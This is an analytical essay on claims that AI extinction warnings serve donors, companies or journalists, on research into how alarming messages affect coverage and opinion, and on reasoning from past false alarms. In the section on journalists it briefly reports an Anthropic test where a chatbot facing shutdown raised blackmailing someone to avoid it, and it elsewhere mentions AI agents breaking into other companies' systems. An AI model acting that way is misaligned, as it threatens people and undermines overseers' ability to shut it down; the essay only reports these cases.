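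Donors had spent most of the previous decade trying to persuade elite institutions. Some AI safety groups now pay to reach the public directly, and here the charge fits the facts much better. All the videos on the own channel of ControlAI, a British non-profit, drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60 per cent of what they made in that time concerned AI's impact on society. They didn't have to discuss extinction, and some mostly cover work and jobs.

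The payments have drawn attention more reliably than they have changed minds. Hank Green, the YouTube star behind SciShow, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

### Companies

Sacks thinks alarm holds AI companies back, but many critics on the other side of politics think it helps them. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI executives with the cigarette makers who met in New York in December 1953 to discuss the evidence against smoking. The cigarette makers asked for more research to make the existing evidence seem too weak to justify regulation. He argues that AI executives use a new tactic. They talk up a future catastrophe, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the technology's makers can control it. Kayser-Bril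 works for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) also argued that a focus on humanity's survival can seem neutral while drawing attention away from immediate harms that are harder to quantify.

Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly a sequence of events. Lists of AI risks in American and European policy documents from before 2023 did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement, praised American companies' voluntary rules seconds later, and within months pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives saw the story worked and kept telling it than that they had a secret plan. Weiss-Blatt's account of the same law is nearly the opposite. She writes that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute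 successfully pushed the EU to include general-purpose AI systems in it, so that alarm led to more regulation of the leading companies. Neither writer shows what the law would have contained without the warnings.

A related accusation is that companies use fear to advertise their products. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, Weiss-Blatt called Sam Altman's public worries "AI panic marketing". She quoted the journalist Brian Merchant, who thought OpenAI need not worry about scaring off customers when it was selling "fearsome power". She also cited Joseph Bernstein's earlier argument that people were, in effect, repeating Facebook's sales pitch to advertisers when they warned that targeted messages on the site had decided elections.

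Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts the seller's claims about a product and objects only to the consequences. He criticized Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, who said in the film *The Social Dilemma* that designers' decisions would give two billion people thoughts they had not intended to have. Vinsel pointed out that Harris offered no evidence that designers could do this on purpose.

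Criti-hype is an error about evidence, and a critic can make it sincerely and without being paid. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes this version of the argument in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He grants that people who predicted imminent superhuman AI mostly meant well, but thinks they gave AI companies free publicity and convinced the White House that the technology was vital to the nation. The charge of criti-hype also applies only if the seller's claims are false or inflated. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, anyone who says that AI agents can attack other companies' systems is reporting something that happened, even if saying so also makes the agents sound impressive.

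The science writer Philip Ball blames journalists and politicians as well as the industry. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he asks why so few of them questioned the basis for Jacob Coxon's statements on leaving Anthropic, or for Evan Hubinger's estimate that the risk of extinction is more than 10 per cent. Most of them assumed that the people who build the technology must know best. Ball quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who complained about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Ball and Bender have a point, because skill at training language models doesn't make anybody an authority on human extinction. But Ball also calls the story one "imposed by the AI industry itself". That description fits Coxon badly, since he attacked his employers as he left. It also fits badly with Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and resigned from Google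 in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about its dangers.

In June 2026 Cal Newport gave the accusation its best-known name, "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames and that it can't prevent this while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if AI companies believe their warnings, they should stop work at once and try to stop everyone else, and that otherwise they are frightening millions of people to benefit their shareholders.

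The dilemma leaves out Amodei's "Race to the Top" argument for staying in the lead while rivals press on. Newport finds this excuse absurd in Ford's case, but Ford could fix its trucks by itself, while no AI company can make its competitors' systems safe. The disagreement is about whether one company's departure would reduce the danger or only change who causes it. Anthropic may be wrong about that, and its answer is convenient, but it may still be sincere. A company that carries on may still believe in the danger. As a reader of Newport's blog pointed out, fossil-fuel companies in the 1970s knew that their business posed grave risks, and they kept selling while concealing what they knew.

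Axios described the problem this creates for AI companies. Their employees work daily with systems that sometimes unnerve them, but almost any way of telling the public about it sounds suspicious. If we treat silence as concealment and warnings as advertising, nothing a company says can count in its favour.

### Journalists and authors

Journalists and authors can sell the warning itself. Weiss-Blatt calls this "panic as a business" and names Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky as people who sell alarm. The clearest example in the Philadelphia Inquirer's report is Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety. One of his videos covered a test at Anthropic in which a chatbot, facing shutdown, raised the possibility of blackmailing someone to prevent it. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper. It then drew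 10 million views.

The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a partisan attack, accuses the Tarbell Center of paying journalists to make AI look like a slow-motion apocalypse. The centre funds reporting on AI and, by the article's calculation, pays an average of more than $7,600 for each piece it supports. If the figure is right, it supports the charge against donors more than the charge against the media, because publications wouldn't need a subsidy for stories that readers eagerly paid for. The figure doesn't show that the centre's money changed any journalist's conclusions.

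Critics of alarm also have products that depend on there being a panic to criticise, such as Weiss-Blatt's newsletter and Newport's opinion article in the New York Times. We can infer very little from this about whether the critics are right.

### What a sincere person would do

Sincere and cynical alarmists can publish the same essay, so to tell them apart we need to look for sacrifices a cynic would be unwilling to make.

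Individual resignations are the best evidence of this kind. Coxon left before his shares vested, and Hinton gave up his job at Google. Both gained public attention, which has some value, but someone who only wanted money would have kept quiet and stayed.

The employees who signed the July letter are a harder case. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), a hostile commentary, notes that many of them will become very rich when their companies go public, and expects well over $100 billion of that equity to go to philanthropy. It presents both points as grounds for suspicion. But a slowdown would probably reduce the value of their shares, so asking for one goes against their financial interest, unless the rules hinder newcomers more than the leading companies. Signing a letter is also a much smaller sacrifice than resigning.

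Anthropic's record is mixed evidence of its sincerity. Delaying its next model gave competitors time to catch up, but Anthropic chose the length of the delay and gained a reputation for caution. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the company had earlier revised its safety policy and dropped what many readers took to be a commitment to pause under certain conditions. Such a commitment is poor evidence of sincerity if the company drops it when it becomes hard to keep. The essay also warns that Anthropic's own people will apparently soon fund the organisations that are supposed to oversee companies like it.

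Fundraising and share sales support the charge, but only weakly. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* reports that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion 17 days after Dario Amodei's essay of January 2026. But the company must have started arranging a deal that large well before the essay appeared, and a sincere company that thought it had to stay at the frontier would also need the money. The article also reports that more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, or about $11 million each. They might have sold because they expected a catastrophe, thought the shares were overpriced, or wanted to spend the money.

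Profit is an odd explanation for donations, since donors usually lose money by making them. However, Moskovitz and another major donor, the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic, and opponents say that the regulation they promote would favour that company. Anthropic replies that good governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and criticises its safety practices, denies that safety advocates raise the alarm to help the AI companies, but he thinks many of them are "too cozy" with the companies and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt the companies much. The money seems more likely to have had that effect than to have led advocates to invent the danger.

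### What a motive can and cannot show

The philosopher Carissa Véliz advises people who hear a frightening prediction to ask who would benefit if they believed it. Véliz (2026) points out in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* that some of the executives who make such predictions are about to take their companies public. She thinks the answer to that question often weakens a prediction quickly, and she is right when the claim rests on the speaker's word.

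A simple calculation shows how much a motive can weaken a warning. Suppose we think there is a 10 per cent chance that a danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9. Then an expert who warns of nine in ten real dangers and only one in ten imaginary ones warns about it. That warning is nine times as likely if the danger is real, so the odds become 9 to 9, or a 50 per cent chance. Now suppose instead that the speaker is paid to warn and would have done so whether or not the danger was real. The chance then stays at 10 per cent.

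A motive can therefore make a person's word worthless, but it can't make the danger less likely than it was before that person spoke. Adelstein made the same point when he told Roytburg that some rich people's belief in a risk "isn't an argument against it". Motive also doesn't matter when others can check the evidence. If outsiders repeat an Anthropic experiment and get the same result, the company's next funding round is irrelevant. Hubinger's 10 per cent is more open to doubts about motive, because nobody can repeat the reasoning that produced it. Personal sacrifice is no substitute for evidence either. Coxon's resignation shows that he believes what he says, but he could still be wrong.

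### Who profits from reassurance

Sacks has interests of his own. Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* that Sacks was publicly arguing in August 2025 that humans remained in control of AI. The New York Times later reported that he had given technology executives unprecedented access to the White House and had tried to profit from his ties to the administration. He called the report a "hoax", according to Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley Ghouls Melt Down Over Report on David Sacks Business Conflicts*. He has since left his post and launched a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections.

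The largest such network on the industry's side is Leading the Future, which favours faster deployment of AI and opposes separate rules in each state. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. The table compares its money with that of its opponents and the philanthropists. CNBC compiled the election figures from Federal Election Commission filings, and UA.News reported them in *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*.

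| Money | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy for existential-risk groups, by Weiss-Blatt's count | $1.6 billion | About ten years to 2024 |
| Raised by Leading the Future | $125 million | July to December 2025 |
| Spent by Leading the Future on congressional races | About $34 million | 2026 elections, to 20 October |
| Spent by groups that want stronger safeguards on congressional races | $39 million | 2026 elections, to 20 October |

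Weiss-Blatt's total averages about $160 million a year over ten years, so Leading the Future alone was raising money faster than the philanthropists had been giving it. In the congressional races, the groups that want safeguards spent slightly more. Anthropic backs some of these groups, so their money does not come only from the donors whom Sacks accuses. In the most expensive contest, a Democratic primary in New York, an Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had written an AI safety law. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.3 million against him, and he lost by four points.

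The AI industry's side gained little from its election spending in November. Its super PACs spent the most in the general election on supporting a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost, as did most of the Republicans they backed, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. If tens of millions of dollars could not reliably win elections, we should be cautious about claims that either side's money created the public's opinion of AI.

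The figures leave out lobbying, state races and advertising by groups that need not name their donors. Leading the Future has such a group, Build American AI, whose director, Nathan Leamer, complained to the New York Post about a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism". The network has moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog alleges breaks disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing The Intercept.

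Reassurance has often been the more profitable message. Kayser-Bril's own examples include cigarette makers who cast doubt on the evidence about smoking and a nuclear industry that always played down the risk of accidents. Weiss-Blatt warned in a 2023 article that irrational fears benefit the people who spread them, and quoted two employees of Meta, which was developing its own AI models, to argue that the fears were overblown.

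## What alarming messages do to the press and the public

Critics who accuse donors, companies and journalists of profiting from alarm assume that alarming messages win coverage, attract readers and change what people believe or do. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption by counting what the press publishes, running experiments that compare people who saw a message with people who didn't, and polling the public. Experiments provide the best evidence that a message caused a change, but they usually measure the change right after a single exposure.

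### How much of the coverage is alarming

Critics fault AI coverage as either too negative or too credulous. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that technologists privately complain about relentlessly negative coverage obsessed with "killer robots", but it argues that journalists are too credulous. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues that dystopian depictions have far outweighed utopian ones. Both sides can easily find examples, so we need to count how often each kind of coverage appears.

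The longest count of press attitudes toward AI, *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016), searched more than three million New York Times articles from January 1986 to May 2016 and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic or pessimistic it was about AI's future, and marked any specific hopes or concerns. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period, but the share of AI articles that expressed a fear of losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s.

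The concern tripled from a low base, with only 231 mentions in thirty years. Fast and Horvitz counted a concern even if only one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it picked out did not express the concern. The true level is therefore uncertain, but such errors seem less likely to explain the rise over time. They found a similar rise in Reddit comments between 2010 and 2015, so the trend was probably not limited to one newspaper.

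Joy's essay probably didn't cause this rise. Coverage of AI reached its lowest level in 1995 and began to climb steeply only in late 2009, more than nine years after the essay appeared. Fast and Horvitz don't know the cause, but they note that the climb followed advances in neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting at which computer scientists discussed the long-term future of AI. A warning and the technical advances may each have contributed.

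Nanotechnology, which Joy also feared, was among the keywords most closely associated with AI articles between 2000 and 2004, along with drones, longevity and the Segway scooter. "Doomsday" is in the sample of keywords for 2010 to 2015. The keywords show what journalists discussed alongside AI, but not whether those who mentioned nanotechnology were writing about grey goo or better materials.

A newer count covers far more outlets. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles on AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to find the 16,312 articles that reported a harm or risk and to assign each to one or more categories of harm.

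| Kind of risk | Share of the articles that reported a harm |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The 7.2 per cent amounts to about 1,180 articles, or less than 3 per cent of all the AI articles collected. The category includes not only extinction but also a loss of control that leads to war or cyber conflict. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 per cent against 6.8). *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a second paper by the same three researchers, covers six countries. It reports that right-leaning American outlets most often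 covered misuse by malicious actors, while left-leaning ones concentrated on social, economic and environmental risks.

These figures are rough. GPT-4o put about 15 per cent of a test sample into a plainly wrong category. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mostly because of paywalls and missing pages. They also counted an article the same way whether extinction appeared in the headline or in only one sentence, so a rare but prominent topic would look minor.

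Elite American newspapers covered AI cautiously before ChatGPT. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles on AI from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. The papers wrote more about everyday uses and current effects than about speculative futures. Their tone was more positive when only an AI tool's developers or vendors discussed it, so companies seem to have promoted AI with optimism at that time. Researchers disagree about coverage after ChatGPT. Vicsek and colleagues cite some studies that found more emphasis on risks and a preprint that found positive coverage still dominant.

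Coverage may have changed greatly since these counts. The media-measurement firm CARMA analysed 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026 for its *Perceptions of AI* (2026), and looked more closely at military uses, a backlash among Generation Z and the role of chief executives. Even this sample ends before the break-in at Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation, so seven per cent could be much too low for the autumn of 2026.

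### Frightening headlines and clicks

A common explanation for alarming coverage is that readers demand it. Freethink quotes Matthew Hutson, who thinks people are "naturally inclined to engage more with threatening news". *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar claim on a very large scale, using records from Upworthy, a website known for click-bait.

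Between January 2013 and April 2015, Upworthy routinely wrote several headlines for one story, showed them to visitors at random and recorded the clicks. Robertson and colleagues analysed 12,448 of these tests, which covered about 54,000 headlines and 205 million views. They used a standard dictionary to count negative words, the most common being "wrong", "bad" and "awful". The headlines in each test led to the same story, so the story could not explain a difference in clicks.

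In relative terms, each negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, and each positive word lowered it by 1 per cent. The average headline drew clicks from 1.39 per cent of views, so one more negative word would raise that to about 1.42 per cent, or three extra clicks per 10,000 views. That may matter to a site with hundreds of millions of views, but it is tiny compared with the jump the YouTuber Drew Spartz saw when he put "murder" in the title of a video about an AI test. His video is a single case, and we know about it because it succeeded.

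Negative words made clicks slightly more likely, but words expressing fear made them less likely. Before seeing the main data, Robertson and colleagues had predicted that words expressing fear, anger and sadness would all attract clicks. Sad words did, but angry words had no clear effect, and an increase of one standard deviation in fear words lowered the odds of a click by 0.7 per cent.

Robertson and colleagues suggest that people may click and share for different reasons, since sharing, unlike clicking, publicly shows what they care about. Earlier research had linked both fear and anger to sharing. If the suggestion is right, a frightening warning might spread widely on social media even though a frightening headline on a news site gets slightly fewer clicks than a sad one.

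Upworthy's visitors had chosen a site that branded itself as positive, and its stories covered subjects such as parenting, entertainment and government. The dictionary method also can't separate a forecast of human extinction from a headline about a child who is scared of school. The tests therefore support a general claim about negative words much better than they support one about warnings of catastrophe.

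### Dystopian fiction and political attitudes

The political scientists Calvert Jones and Celia Paris looked at whether alarming stories affect moral judgement, which clicks don't measure. In an article for the political science site Good Authority, they reported five uses of "dystopia" or "dystopian" in a news database for 1985 and 25,078 about three decades later. These are raw counts, and the database presumably grew too, but dystopian stories had plainly become popular, especially with young people.

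Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, ran three experiments with 272 adults and over 700 people of college age. One group in each experiment read an extract from *The Hunger Games* and watched scenes from the film, in which downtrodden people rebel against a cruel elite. A control group read and watched nothing. Participants then rated how justifiable various actions are if people perceive a government as unjust, on a scale from 0 ("never justifiable") to 100 ("always justifiable"). The table gives the average ratings of 550 people across the three experiments.

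| Action | After *The Hunger Games* | No story |
|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 73 | 74 |
| Property damage | 34 | 28 |
| Cyber-attacks | 34 | 30 |
| Violent protest | 27 | 21 |
| Armed rebellion | 27 | 20 |

The story raised the rating for armed rebellion by seven points on a scale from "never" to "always", which is not the same as 7 per cent more people supporting it. Both groups' ratings stayed much closer to "never".

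To find out whether any violence would have this effect, Jones and Paris showed another group violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films. The scenes did not significantly change their views. In the third experiment, one group read news reports and watched footage of the Thai protests of 2013 and 2014, including tear gas and bloody injuries. This also had little effect. Jones and Paris concluded that the story of justified rebellion, rather than the violence, mattered.

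The third experiment supports them less firmly than the other two. The group that saw *The Hunger Games* gave violent protest and armed rebellion ratings about five points higher than the group that saw nothing, a difference too small to rule out chance. Jones and Paris also used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction and so reach statistical significance more easily.

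Brown and Duguid had feared that Joy's gloom would weaken society's ability to respond. Jones and Paris looked for a similar effect but found none. People who had seen the dystopian story trusted politicians no less than the control group did, and were no less likely to say they would sign petitions or contact their representatives. However, the heroes of *The Hunger Games* fight back, an example Joy's essay did not offer.

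Warnings about AI also have a less obvious human villain than this kind of fiction, and most call for laws or research rather than rebellion. In Good Authority, Jones and Paris mention work by Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, who found that science fiction about "killer robots" did not affect the general public's views on autonomous weapons, though it seemed to influence heavy consumers of science fiction. Warnings about machines may therefore affect people quite differently from stories about tyrants.

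### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Like AlgorithmWatch, *Nature* complained in a 2023 editorial that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this idea in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants in the main groups each read five headlines, with their opening text, about either existential threats from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results.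 Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, reading about existential threats from AI made people rate it as more capable of causing them. Ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31, but this rise was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run. The correction matters because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and some would probably have appeared to be confirmed by chance.

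Reading about extinction did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms as well. The best evidence of distraction came from the second, in which these readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction. But the third and largest experiment found a difference of 0.11 in the opposite direction, small enough to be chance. The experiments give no good reason to think that a few headlines about extinction make people care less about present harms, though the flat denial in the paper's title is a little too strong.

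According to an extract on the website of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, *Nature*'s editorial argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also argued that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. These effects could lead a government to neglect discrimination even if every voter remained worried about it. People using a rating scale can also report more concern about every problem at once, whereas a legislature has limited time to address them.

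The evidence about institutions is weaker. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) judges the distraction argument largely unsupported, because attention to immediate concerns has not fallen and has sometimes grown alongside talk of extinction. This counts against a strong version of the argument, but attention to present harms might have grown even faster without that talk. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions. The review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

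### What surveys can tell us

How alarmed the public appears depends heavily on the question asked. Fast and Horvitz cite a 2015 poll in which one in three people believed the rise of AI threatened humanity. But when the Seismic Foundation asked people to rank their concerns about AI, existential risk came last. These results are compatible, since a person can believe AI threatens humanity and still worry more about losing a job. Hoes and Gilardi's participants showed the same pattern in June 2024, rating extinction as less likely than immediate harms but about equally serious if it happened.

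To measure a change in concern, pollsters have to ask comparable samples the same question at different times, and even then they don't learn why opinion changed. If a monthly poll found that the share of people worried about AI rose from 50 to 60 per cent in September 2026, Coxon's resignation could have caused the rise, but so could the break-in at Hugging Face, which people were still reading about, or the advertising in an election campaign that AI companies were helping to fund. Public worry can also increase press coverage, because editors commission more stories on subjects that already worry their readers.

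Asking people whether they saw a particular warning is not enough to measure its effect, because those who follow news about AI's dangers were probably more worried to begin with. Researchers could interview the same people before and after the warning and compare the change in worry among those who saw it with the change among those who did not. The two groups might still differ in what else they read, so a randomised experiment would be more convincing, though also more artificial.

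David Sacks relied on an even weaker comparison when he blamed donors for the gap between Chinese and American opinion of AI. The two countries also differ in their media, their politics and their recent economic growth, and a survey taken at one time cannot separate the effects of these differences from any effect of donors.

Surveys can also miss how people interpret a warning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people saw Evan Hubinger's post supporting Coxon as either a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing. Someone who thinks a warning is advertising might worry more about the company but no more about the technology, and a single question about "concern" would not distinguish between those worries.

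### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the suspect had earlier told podcast reporters that AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race". It also describes a manifesto that listed AI executives to kill.

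Abrams argues that people who think the world is about to end tolerate more risk and are more willing to take or support extreme action. If so, executives who talk about apocalypse may be encouraging attacks on their own industry. Abrams's other examples are the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths whose leader came to favour violence to stop AI, and Theodore Kaczynski, who justified his bombings as a way to bring down modern technology. Abrams also cites the Islamic State and white supremacists, who have used visions of collapse to justify killing.

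The suspect's statement, if the report is accurate, is good evidence that he believed AI would end humanity, and it makes that belief a plausible motive. It does not show where the belief came from, or that calmer language from executives would have stopped him. Apocalyptic beliefs are also common for reasons unrelated to AI companies. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans thought they were living in the end times.

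We can also learn almost nothing from these cases about how much warnings raise the risk of violence, because Abrams picked them for being violent. To estimate the effect, we would need to know how many people heard the same warnings and did not become violent, and how often similar people attack others for different reasons. Millions of people have heard that AI might kill everyone, so a few attacks could occur whether warnings have no effect on the rate of violence or have doubled a very low rate.

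Kaczynski is an especially awkward example of alarming messages causing violence, since no chief executive had alarmed him and he wrote a warning himself. Joy took the same reasoning seriously and responded with a magazine essay, so the argument alone is a poor explanation of Kaczynski's violence.

Jones and Paris's experiments give Abrams some indirect support, because they show that a story can make violence seem slightly more justified. But their story was about oppression, and they thought dystopian fiction "highly unlikely by itself" to send people into the streets. If their results apply to AI, whom a message blames may matter more than how large a danger it describes. A headline like Cal Newport's, which says that Anthropic has threatened to kill billions of people, might then be riskier than a sober estimate of the probability of extinction, even though Newport wrote it to criticise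 alarm.

Abrams's call for a discussion "based on facts and not fear" is good advice about exaggeration, but it does not help with a warning that is both frightening and well supported. If such a warning contributed to an attack, that would be a serious harm from publishing it, and perhaps a reason to word it carefully, but the warning would be no less accurate.

### Where the findings agree and clash

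The content analyses, experiments and surveys all indicate that, at least until 2024, extinction was a minor theme in coverage of AI and not the public's main worry. The finding is more credible because these methods have different weaknesses. For example, a language model's mistakes in sorting articles would not affect how participants in an experiment rate their fears.

The effects in the two attitude experiments are also similar in size. A rise of 0.25 to 0.28 on a scale from one to five is about 6 or 7 per cent of the scale's length, and *The Hunger Games* moved opinion on armed rebellion by 7 per cent of the slider. Both changes followed a brief exposure. Years of warnings might add to the effect, or people might get used to them. Upworthy's headlines drew fewer clicks as the site aged, which Robertson and colleagues think may be because its methods lost their novelty.

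The clearest conflict is between the belief that fear attracts readers and the finding that words of fear slightly repelled them. Differences between clicking and sharing might explain this, but Robertson and colleagues did not measure sharing. A second conflict is that Jones and Paris found that real news hardly changed opinions, whereas Hoes and Gilardi found that rewritten news headlines did, probably because they measured different things. It is easier to persuade someone that AI is capable of great harm than that violence is justified. None of these experiments tested Abrams's claim directly, which would require giving people a real warning about AI and then asking them about both harm and violence.

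## What past false alarms can show about a new warning

A speaker's motives and an audience's reactions leave open whether a warning is true. Many sceptics answer that question by pointing to earlier warnings that came to nothing. James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, does so in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, where he calls AI "the latest in a series of panics". In 1964 the New Republic announced an age of famine, but obesity became the problem instead. Writers in the early 1970s thought the earth could not sustain 4 billion people, and it now has 8 billion. The argument runs as follows:

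1. People predicted ruin from earlier technologies and trends.
2. The ruin did not come.
3. The warning about AI is the same kind of prediction.
4. So the warning about AI is probably wrong.

This can make the conclusion probable, but only if the list of earlier warnings is fair and AI belongs on it. Lewis's list is not entirely fair. He leaves out nuclear war, the one existential risk he considers real, though he thinks disarmament has reduced it. He also includes a pundit's 2019 forecast of a pandemic that would quickly kill tens of millions, which he counts as a failure because Covid-19 killed 7 million over three years. The number was too high, but people who took the warning seriously in 2019 were better informed than those who dismissed it.

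Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* makes a more careful version of the argument. It dates the first popular fear that technology would destroy civilisation to the years just after the First World War, and finds similar fears about nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation, global warming and AI. So many similar predictions suggest that something besides evidence keeps producing them. But Palladium grants that people should judge the reasoning behind each prediction separately. Its earliest example was also partly right. Some writers between the wars expected the bombing of cities to end civilisation, and the Second World War did bring that bombing, though civilisation survived.

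The writer Scott Alexander attacks the crudest version of the argument from false alarms in the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024). This version holds that people once worried about coffee and coffee was fine, so AI will be fine too. Alexander replies that anyone can make the opposite list, of dangers people underestimated, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin. To use old panics against a new warning, a critic would have to show that needless panics are more common than neglected dangers. Alexander doubts that anyone has shown this, though a few researchers have tried to count such cases.

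He admits that his own side makes the same mistake. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to tell how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. The story shows that an expert can be wrong about what is impossible, which nobody doubted, but it is not evidence about superintelligence in particular.

How much an example proves depends on how the speaker found it. Someone who looks for a failed warning will find one, so finding it is not evidence of how often warnings fail. One warning drawn at random from a complete list would be weak evidence, and a hundred would be strong evidence. Lewis's list is better evidence than a single anecdote about coffee, but he chose the warnings on it because they failed.

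### Which cases to count

Suppose that somebody does compile a fair list. A simple way to turn it into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician. If *s* disasters occurred in *n* past cases, the rule puts the probability of disaster in the next case at

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The rule assumes that before seeing any cases we thought every rate of disaster between 0 and 100 per cent equally likely. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary disaster and one imaginary non-disaster to the list, so we don't conclude that something is impossible just because it hasn't happened yet.

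| Cases counted | Disasters | Probability in the next case |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1/5, or 20% |
| 20 | 0 | 1/22, or about 4.5% |
| 20 | 1 | 2/22, or about 9% |
| 100 | 0 | 1/102, or about 1% |

The 20 cases might be technologies that scientists thought could kill millions of people. A critic could get to 100 by adding scares about coffee, video games and the like, which would cut the estimate by more than three-quarters without teaching anyone anything about AI. Someone who wanted a higher number could count only technologies whose own developers warned of extinction. With three such cases the estimate is 20 per cent, but most of that comes from the two imaginary cases. Reclassifying just one of the 20 as a disaster would double the original estimate.

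Laplace's starting assumption is also questionable. With no cases, the rule gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster, which is far too high for most technologies. A common alternative adds half a disaster and half a non-disaster instead of one of each, which gives a 2.4 per cent chance of disaster after 20 cases without one.

We can't calculate which reference class to use. The best we can do is choose past cases that resemble the new one in ways that affect the harm, such as whether the technology can spread by itself and whether people can contain an early accident. People who disagree about AI usually disagree about these resemblances, so their choice of reference class tends to reflect the positions they already hold.

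### What a warning adds

Even a warning that is usually wrong can be informative. Suppose that 5 per cent of new technologies are dangerous, and that people warn about 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 50 per cent of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but they show how the reasoning works. Among 1,000 technologies, 50 are dangerous and 45 of those attract warnings. Of the 950 harmless ones, 475 attract warnings. That makes 520 warnings, of which 45 are right, so Bayes' rule gives

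(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 0.045 / 0.52 ≈ 8.7%

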